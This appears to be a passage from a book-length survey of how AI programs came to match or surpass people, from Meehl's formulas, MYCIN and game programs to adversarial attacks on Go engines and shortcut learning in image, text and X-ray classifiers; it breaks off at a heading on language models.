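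A formula fails when the outcome depends on a rare fact that it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anybody who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula, and broken legs are too rare to include in it. An expert who knows such a fact has reason to overrule the formula, but in practice people overrule formulas too often. In another of Meehl's cases, 14 counsellors predicted students' grades, and those who had seen the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever beaten it in a study.

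### MYCIN

If-then rules can express advice that doesn't fit easily into a weighted sum, such as "avoid this drug if the patient is pregnant". In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using several hundred such rules that they wrote with the help of specialists. The program started from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, found the rules that could support it, and asked the user for the facts those rules required.

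In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summary. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer program. An earlier test on blood infections had lacked this precaution, so its encouraging results were hard to interpret.

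The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Neither MYCIN nor the patients' own doctors ever failed to cover a treatable infection, but the doctors often prescribed more drugs than necessary to achieve this.

In this small test, MYCIN reached the milestone of outperforming the average specialist. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN got 52 favourable ones while the best specialist got 50, a difference too small to rank one above the other. Everyone's scores were low partly because the judges disagreed. In one case, half of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other half marked it wrong for leaving out a second drug. MYCIN relied on people to examine the patient and summarise the findings. Yu and colleagues suggest that it did well partly because it always checked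 for rare diseases, which is much the same advantage that Dawes found in formulas. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

### How a program searches a game

Game-tree search can test a decision before making it, which neither formulas nor MYCIN could do, because the rules of a game determine exactly what each move leads to. A chess program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, typically with a weighted sum of features such as the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

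Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent will choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2. Because the opponent can choose that reply, B is worth at most 2, whatever the second reply leads to. The program can therefore play A without examining the second reply to B.

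This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that the program can already guarantee itself, here 3, and beta is the lowest score that the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a line of play as soon as its score cannot fall between the two. Pruning reduces the amount of computation and never changes the move that the program chooses.

How many positions this removes depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had to look at both replies to learn that B was worth 2, and then at both replies to A. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking eight moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, leads to 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.3 trillion. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only about 3 million of them.

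The smaller number is how many positions the program must examine to prove its score is right. To show that it can get at least that score, it needs one good move at each of its own four turns and must consider every reply at each of the opponent's four, which makes 35⁴ positions. To show that it can't get more, it must consider every move of its own and one good reply to each, which makes another 35⁴. The best line of play for both sides is in both sets, so the total is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or 3,001,249. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, but programs get close by first trying captures and moves that looked good in a shallower search. Several have come within 50% of the minimum. With the same amount of computing, good ordering lets a program look almost twice as far ahead.

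### Champions beaten between 1979 and 1997

Programs of this kind, with very different amounts of search, played world champions at four board games.

| Program and game | Opponent | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKG 9.8, backgammon | Luigi Villa, 1979 | Won 7–1 | A hand-written scoring formula |
| Chinook, draughts | Marion Tinsley, 1992 | Lost 2–4, with 33 draws | Hand-tuned features and a library of openings |
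| Deep Blue, chess | Garry Kasparov, May 1997 | Won 3½–2½ | About 8,000 features and openings chosen by grandmasters |
| Logistello, Othello | Takeshi Murakami, August 1997 | Won 6–0 | The kinds of pattern to look for |

The backgammon result is the earliest and the least convincing. Hans Berliner's program hardly searched, because the dice multiply the possible continuations too quickly for it to look far ahead. It relied on a scoring formula whose weights shifted smoothly as the game went on. The program beat Villa, a world champion, but it was probably not the better player. The match was to seven points, which is short enough for dice to decide, and Berliner's own analysis afterwards found that Villa had made the better moves and the program had rolled better numbers.

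Chinook, a draughts program by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, combined search with a database of the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The team had computed these results by working backwards from the end of the game. Tinsley, who had lost fewer than ten games in some forty years, still beat Chinook in 1992. Chinook won the title in 1994 after an unfinished rematch. The team kept computing, and in 2007 it proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and from then on Chinook could not lose to anyone. The proof is better evidence than any match that Chinook had surpassed human players, especially since Tinsley died in 1995 and the rematch could never be completed.

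Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second on custom chips. It also used a great deal of human chess knowledge, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 to test and develop, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. IBM's team prepared in secret after losing to Kasparov in Philadelphia earlier that year, so he had no games by the new version to study, while the team could study his whole career. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that analysts later judged a draw. Deep Blue won the match by one point, and IBM declined a rematch.

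Nobody has similar doubts about Logistello, which won every game. Its author, Michael Buro, chose the patterns of discs himself but used regression to find more than a million weights from millions of scored positions. In effect, he applied the statisticians' method for weighing test scores and grades to a board game. Logistello therefore needed much less hand-written knowledge than Deep Blue, and it beat the champion it faced by a much wider margin.

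### Learning from games against itself

A program needs examples to learn from, and strong players produce a limited number of games. Self-play removes that limit by having the program learn from games against itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM from the early 1990s, showed how well self-play could work. The program used a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights arranged in layers, to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

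The network started with random weights. After each move, TD-Gammon adjusted them to bring its estimate for the earlier position closer to its estimate for the new one. If it estimated its chance of winning at 60% before a pair of turns and 70% after them, the first estimate was probably too low, and a small correction might raise it to 61%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the later estimate. Over hundreds of thousands of games, the effect of these results spread backwards from the last positions to the first. The dice helped because they led the program into positions that its own choice of moves would never have reached.

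TD-Gammon became a good intermediate player when given only the raw position of the pieces. To reach the level of the best human players, it needed features that Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program. A version trained on 1.5 million games lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games in 1993. The result was too close to give a clear date for when machines surpassed people at backgammon, but it is better evidence than the 1979 match. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying TD-Gammon's choices.

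The same idea took two decades to work in Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves and nobody had found a good way to score a position by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two large neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. The first began with supervised learning on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It then improved through self-play, and positions from those games trained the second network. During a match, AlphaGo explored the suggested moves more deeply than the others and gradually focused on those that kept leading to good estimates. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. In the game AlphaGo lost, Lee found a move the program had rated very unlikely, and AlphaGo played poorly for some time afterwards.

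In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind gave AlphaZero no knowledge of how to play beyond the rules. The program searched before each move and chose a better move than its network alone would have suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest that move without searching and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search more effective, and the program produced better games to learn from.

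In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The result was not a milestone, because people had long since stopped being competitive at chess, but it showed that a program could do without both Deep Blue's thousands of hand-written features and any record of human play. AlphaZero relied instead on computing power, with DeepMind using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games.

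### Poker and regret

Ordinary game-tree search fails in poker because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it, and if a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling. A good strategy must therefore mix its actions, including bluffs, in the right proportions.

The leading poker programs found these proportions by minimising regret, which is how much better a player would have done by choosing differently. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a program that plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. In the next round it plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time, in proportion to those regrets, and then adds the new regrets to its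 totals. If two copies of the program play each other for long enough, their average play approaches the one strategy that can't be exploited, which is to play each option a third of the time. In poker, a program keeps such totals for every decision it might face, and weights the regrets at each decision by how likely the other players and the cards are to lead there.

Cepheus, also from the University of Alberta, applied this to two-player limit hold'em. It ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Its creators proved its strength without a match against people, by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win from it. On average, that was less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand, too little for a lifetime of play to distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Few other milestones are as secure, because this result doesn't depend on which people played.

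No-limit poker, in which players can bet any amount they have, is far too large to solve in this way. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and a more exact one for the current situation during play. Each night it also filled in gaps in the rough strategy that its opponents' bets had exposed. In January 2017 it played four leading professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands, enough to limit the role of luck, and finished about 1.8 million dollars ahead in chips.

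Pluribus, which the same two researchers built with Facebook, extended the result to six-player games in 2019. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won an estimated 4.8% of the larger compulsory bet per hand, after the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the effect of luck. The standard error was 2.5%, so the lead was just under two standard errors and much less certain than Libratus' result. With more than two players, minimising regret is also not guaranteed to produce a strategy that nobody can exploit. Libratus and Pluribus both learned only by playing against themselves.

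### Video games and their handicaps

A program may win a video game because it can click faster or see more of the screen than a person, which makes it hard to tell whether it also plays more cleverly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is an example of this problem. It learned first from recordings of human games, then by playing against earlier versions of itself and opponents trained to find its weaknesses. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each.

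The conditions favoured AlphaStar. It could see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals, but during battles it could make bursts of precise actions that no person could match. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races, a race TLO did not normally play. DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so neither player could use earlier games to prepare for the next. MaNa later beat a version that had to move a camera as people do.

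In 2019, DeepMind tested a new version of AlphaStar under stricter conditions. It used a camera view, could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. Playing anonymously on the game's European server, it reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. This was a fairer test, but it didn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best players. Its opponents also couldn't prepare for it, because they didn't know which player was a program.

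OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, a game between teams of five, faced opponents who knew they were playing a program. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a restricted version of the game with 17 of its more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but some teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

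### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go programs seemed too far ahead of people for that to happen. By 2022 the strongest freely available one was KataGo, which had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero had. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacking program could query KataGo's network without limit during training, while KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could not adapt.

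The first attack on KataGo exploited a technicality in the scoring rules that computers use. KataGo sometimes passed too early and left the attacker's doomed stones on the board, which reduced KataGo's territory under those rules. Go players objected that no person would score the game that way. The second attack worked under any rules and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any person. Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program.

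The attacker won by making KataGo misjudge one shape. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside while play continues elsewhere. A person of moderate skill would see that the ring was in danger. KataGo rates its position as almost certainly winning until it is too late to save the stones, and losing such a large group decides the game. Extra search helps, but the attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move.

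One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur well below professional level, learned the trick by studying the attacking program's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help. The same method beat several other superhuman programs, which suggests that the fault isn't specific to KataGo. These programs are still far stronger than professionals who play in the usual way, so the milestone stands under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how a program will do against someone who has studied its mistakes.

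KataGo's developer began training it on the positions it got wrong, which worked against the attack that had supplied them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attacks still succeeded. After the developer added positions from two further attacks in February 2024, the researchers retrained an older attacking program, which learned to lead KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which could beat any professional, even when KataGo made 65,536 search steps per move. This win rate was lower than before, which suggests that the extra training made attacks harder to find. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network, but neither held up against a newly trained attacker.

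## Classifiers trained on examples, and the shortcuts they take

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or pairs of sentences, into categories. Researchers usually score it on a fixed set of items, so, unlike KataGo, it doesn't face an opponent who looks for its mistakes. Between 2015 and 2021, classifiers and related programs that transcribe speech or find answers in a text matched or passed human scores on several well-known tests. When other researchers altered the items on tests like these in ways that should have made little difference, many scores fell sharply.

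### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a neural network converts each example, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, into a score for every category. Its weights usually begin as random numbers, so its first scores are useless. The training procedure measures the error between the scores and the example's label, and works out how that error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with more examples.

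Suppose a program predicts a number by multiplying a measurement by a single weight. The measurement is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the right answer is 3. The program predicts 1, so its squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from the weight raises it to 0.9, which changes the prediction to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 1.44. Modern networks adjust millions of weights at once in this way.

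A network with millions of weights can memorise its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them only for scoring. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for checking progress and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers do not publish.

### Human scores matched or passed, 2015 to 2021

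| Task | Date | Machine | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | February 2015 | 4.94% wrong | 5.1% wrong | One trained person |
| Transcribing telephone calls (Switchboard) | October 2016 | 5.9% of words wrong | 5.9% of words wrong | Professional transcribers |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | 2016 | 97.5% of diseased eyes caught, 93.4% of healthy eyes cleared | Similar | Eye specialists |
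| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD) | January 2018 | 82.65% exactly right | 82.30% exactly right | Online workers |
| Average of eight language tasks (SuperGLUE) | January 2021 | 90.3 points | 89.8 points | Online workers |

Neural networks began to dominate the ImageNet contest in 2012. The winning network, now known as AlexNet, got 16.4% of the photographs wrong, while the runner-up, which used older methods, got 26.2% wrong. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

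Microsoft's team passed the human figure a few months later. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) explains that this figure came from one person, who practised on other ImageNet photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, with 13 example photographs of each category on screen. With 1,500 photographs, the human error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, several times the machine's lead of 0.16 points. The machine's score also came from six networks combined, and the best single network got 5.71% wrong on the photographs used for checking progress. December 2015 is a safer date for the milestone, because another Microsoft system then reached an error rate of 3.6%, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, although the comparison is still with one person.

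People and machines made different mistakes. People confused similar categories, such as some of the 120 kinds of dog, or forgot that a category existed. The network made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights, which often appeared among other objects. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines generally recognise objects better than people, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

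The speech result was a tie, so it doesn't strictly count as a milestone. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, Microsoft's system made as many errors as the professional transcribers the company had tested. IBM then tested more careful transcribers and found a human error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft equalled later in 2017.

Google trained its program for the eye photographs on about 128,000 images labelled by 54 eye doctors. The correct answer for each test image was the majority opinion of seven or eight specialists. A program trained on many doctors' labels can do well on such a test because one doctor's occasional mistakes have little effect on what it learns. It can match the majority opinion more closely than most individual specialists do, but the test cannot show that it detects disease that specialists as a group would miss.

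### How a shortcut passes a test

Testing a network on held-out examples shows whether it has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples usually come from the same collection, so they contain the same misleading patterns, and a network that relies on those patterns as a shortcut still passes the test, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

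"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures with the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. At least two other rules would also have passed the first test, one based on shape and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the score on that test could not show which rule the network was using.

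A numerical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows standing on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. One program answers "cow" whenever it detects grass and "camel" otherwise. Another recognises the animals themselves and is right 90% of the time on any background.

| 1,000 test photographs | Correct by background | Correct by animal |
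|---|---|---|
| From the same collection | 900 | 900 |
| Half of each animal on grass, half on sand | 500 | 900 |
| 90% of cows on sand, 90% of camels on grass | 100 | 900 |

If people scored 88% on the original collection, both programs would appear to have surpassed them. Testing with 100,000 photographs from the same collection would make the 90% estimate more precise, but only photographs that show the animals against unusual backgrounds can distinguish the two programs.

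Training tends to produce shortcuts because it only reduces error. Once an easy cue has removed most of the error, little remains to push the weights towards a harder rule. Collecting more data doesn't help if the new data contains the same cue. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in a picture, could not have told stars from moons by location.

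### Reading tests with the cues disturbed

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, altered SQuAD questions when the best program still trailed people, with an F1 score of 84.7 to their 91.2. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a program marks "John Elway of Denver", half of the words it marked are correct, and it has found all of the correct words. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, usually written as 67.

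One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", to the end of the passage. One of the leading programs then changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Jia and Liang produced such sentences in bulk with software that replaced names, numbers and other words in each question, inserted a false answer and turned the result into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

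Across 1,000 questions, the average F1 score of 16 programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That figure makes the programs look worse than they were, because the researchers tried adding up to five different sentences per question and kept whichever lowered the score most. Any reader is likely to slip once in five attempts, and people's score also fell in this version, from 92.6 to 79.5. In a fairer comparison, with one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost almost 29.

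*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that misleading cues accounted for all of a program's success on a test of arguments. Each item in the test gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the reader must choose the assumption that links the reason to the claim. For example, "it is raining" supports "you should take an umbrella" if it is bad to get wet, but not if it is good to get wet. Niven and Kao took BERT, a Google network that had already learned to fill in missing words in a large amount of text, and trained it on 1,210 labelled arguments. In the best of 20 runs, it got 77% right. People averaged 79.8% without training in the task and 90.9% with it.

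The word "not" was one of many cues. In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. A program that always chose the assumption with "not", and guessed on the remaining items, would get about 57% right (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT combined this cue with others and got up to 71% right when it saw only the two assumptions, without the argument needed to choose sensibly between them.

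To remove these cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became correct. Every assumption was then right once and wrong once, and any rule that looked only at the assumptions would get exactly half the answers right. BERT averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of the trained program, though it was unlikely to learn more than the cues from 1,210 examples full of them.

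In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen guessed which shortcuts programs would use to decide whether one sentence implies another. For each shortcut, they wrote sentence pairs on which it gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made from the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
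| Accept any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The programs had trained on MNLI, a popular collection in which 2,158 examples fit the first shortcut and 261 contradict it. The shortcut is therefore right in 89% of the cases where it applies, almost the same rate as in the example of cows and camels.

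McCoy and colleagues' own test, HANS, had 10,000 sentence pairs for each shortcut, and the shortcut gave the right answer for half of them. BERT and three other programs almost always answered that half correctly. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would get 50%, so they were consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. It got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Training on examples like those in HANS reduced the failures, which suggests that gaps in MNLI partly caused them.

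### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In 2017, researchers at Stanford presented CheXNet, a network they said could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists can. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

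A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both. When it was tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure could be higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so much of the network's apparent skill could have come from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

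A rule that uses only where an X-ray was taken can predict pneumonia fairly well. Suppose it ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and treats X-rays from the same place as ties, which count half. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so the rule's AUC is the average of 0.91 and 0.80, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. On X-rays from Indiana, where telling Mount Sinai from the NIH didn't help, the network's AUC was 0.815.

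That drop might have had other causes, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained networks on 10,000 patients from each of the two places, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the places.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
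| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on the ordinary held-out test and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the difference between the first and last rows is hard to explain without the shortcut.

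Another network could tell, more than 99.9% of the time, which of the two places an X-ray came from. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital. Training on X-rays from one hospital might not solve it either, because a network could tell X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

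Scores can also fall on new patients from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test and 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution. The second group extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so its patients may have differed from those in the original test. This makes the drop weaker evidence of a shortcut than Zech and colleagues' experiment.

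### Whether the failures show a missing ability

People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a student who memorises a history book may do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands the subject. Some laboratory rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using small differences in colour, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision.

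*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics are sceptical of machines' results but rarely of the human results they compare them with, so they may judge machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. This is a reasonable complaint about experiments that gave the altered items only to machines. It applies less to Jia and Liang, who also tested people and found that a random distracting sentence hardly affected their answers.

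A program that fails in an odd way may also still have the ability being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular situation. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Firestone argues that researchers should look for similar obstacles before concluding that a machine differs deeply from people.

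One such obstacle is the fixed list of answers a network must choose from. Image networks confidently label certain patterns of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd to a person, but "stripes" is not on the list. When Firestone and a colleague restricted people's answers in the same way, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Networks also differ from people in how they take in a picture. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network label a cat as a dog, while people see no difference. In one experiment, researchers passed pictures through a model of the human retina before the networks classified them. The changes needed to cause the error then became visible and dog-like, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog".

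Training can also hide what a network can learn. Most image networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture more than shape. When Geirhos and other researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, the networks classified by shape.

Firestone's example of a real difference is judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks did little better than chance in a 2018 study, and none of the usual obstacles seemed to explain the gap. Even this example may have been too pessimistic about networks. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that networks might manage such visual reasoning tasks without the feedback connections that earlier researchers had thought necessary.

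The distinction helps explain BERT's result on HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite other tests in which BERT matched verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT had therefore learned some of what HANS requires, but its training on MNLI had not led it to use this. That is relevant to what a kind of network could learn, but a milestone depends on what the trained program does, and a hospital doesn't benefit from an ability that its X-ray program doesn't use.

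### Consistency rises with accuracy

Fragile answers may be only a stage that programs pass through as they master a task, in which case the failures of 2017 to 2019 are a poor guide to later programs. The best support for this view is a 2026 experiment by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, which tested nine language models on 24 versions of each question and found that models were more consistent where they were more accurate. The 24 versions combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three treatments of stray characters and two settings for how random the answers were. The experiment used 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and produced about 130,000 answers. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on film reviews to 45% on GPQA.

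Consistency rose by about 1.05 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. But if a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would answer all 24 wordings of a question correctly for only 48% of questions (0.97²⁴). On film reviews, the models were consistent on 81 to 94% of questions. Their errors were therefore concentrated on a few questions, and rewording the others rarely changed the answer.

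The researchers found the same pattern in an existing benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between average accuracy and consistency was 0.91 across datasets. They infer that consistency depends mainly on how well models have learned a task, and that it will improve along with accuracy, without special effort. They also suggest that older tasks, which researchers have largely abandoned, may now be safe to hand over to models.

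This last suggestion goes further than the experiment supports, because rewording a question doesn't remove a shortcut. The program that identifies cows by the grass would give the same answer to every version of "Which animal is this?", since the grass stays in the picture. It would be perfectly consistent and still fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Consistency can mean little by itself. On a set of financial questions in the table benchmark, a small Llama model scored 4% for accuracy but had the highest consistency score of the 14 models listed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to deliberate attacks or to changes that alter the meaning. Their study is good evidence that sensitivity to wording fades as models improve, but it doesn't show whether reliance on shortcuts fades too.

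### Which milestones held up

The photograph milestone holds for pictures like those in ImageNet. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* cites an analysis of one leading entry in the 2016 contest, in which hard pictures and plainly wrong predictions made up only 43% of the errors. The rest were not clearly the machine's mistakes, because they came from problems such as wrong labels or two categories with nearly the same meaning. The milestone does not extend to pictures with unusual textures and backgrounds, where networks of that period failed but people did not.

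On Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers discussing a set topic, the error rate of IBM's 2017 speech recognition system was within half a percentage point of that of human transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the system got 10.3% of words wrong, compared with 6.8% for the transcribers. These calls are harder to transcribe, so the wider gap doesn't show that the system relied on a shortcut, but it does show that the near tie on Switchboard didn't extend to this kind of conversation.

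Zech and colleagues cite a 2017 study that tested a different program, which detects eye disease, at several outside hospitals. Its AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, so it could clearly detect disease in unfamiliar places, but its agreement with human experts ranged from 65.8% to 91.2%. A program that varies this much may match specialists at one hospital but not at another.

CheXNet based its claim to match radiologists on NIH X-rays alone, so differences between hospitals could not have inflated its result. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on those X-rays, its AUC was 0.750 at the NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, which is not a significant difference, but it fell to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had a larger drop in AUC when tested in Indiana, because it had relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

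Every passage in the original SQuAD contained an answer, so a program could often answer a question by finding the phrase that best resembled it. To remove this shortcut, the designers added more than 50,000 questions in 2018 that looked answerable but were not, and programs passed the human score on this version in 2019. The 16 programs that Jia and Liang tested were older and had never reached the human score, so their failures do not undermine the later result. BERT's near-human score on the argument test, by contrast, disappeared completely once the cues were removed.

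Whether programs have surpassed people at the tasks in SuperGLUE remains unsettled. Some of these tasks, like those in HANS, involve judging whether one sentence implies another, and the programs that passed the human score in 2021 had also trained on labelled examples that may have contained cues. They led by only half a point, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* showed that the human score came from small samples and majority votes. A fair comparison would require testing people and those same programs on new items without the cues.

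## Language models and problems whose answers can be checked

Language models need far fewer labelled examples of each task than the programs that passed the human score on SuperGLUE. They have gone furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check their work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) traces their progress from gold medals at a contest for school students in July 2025 to a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

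### From predicting text to solving problems

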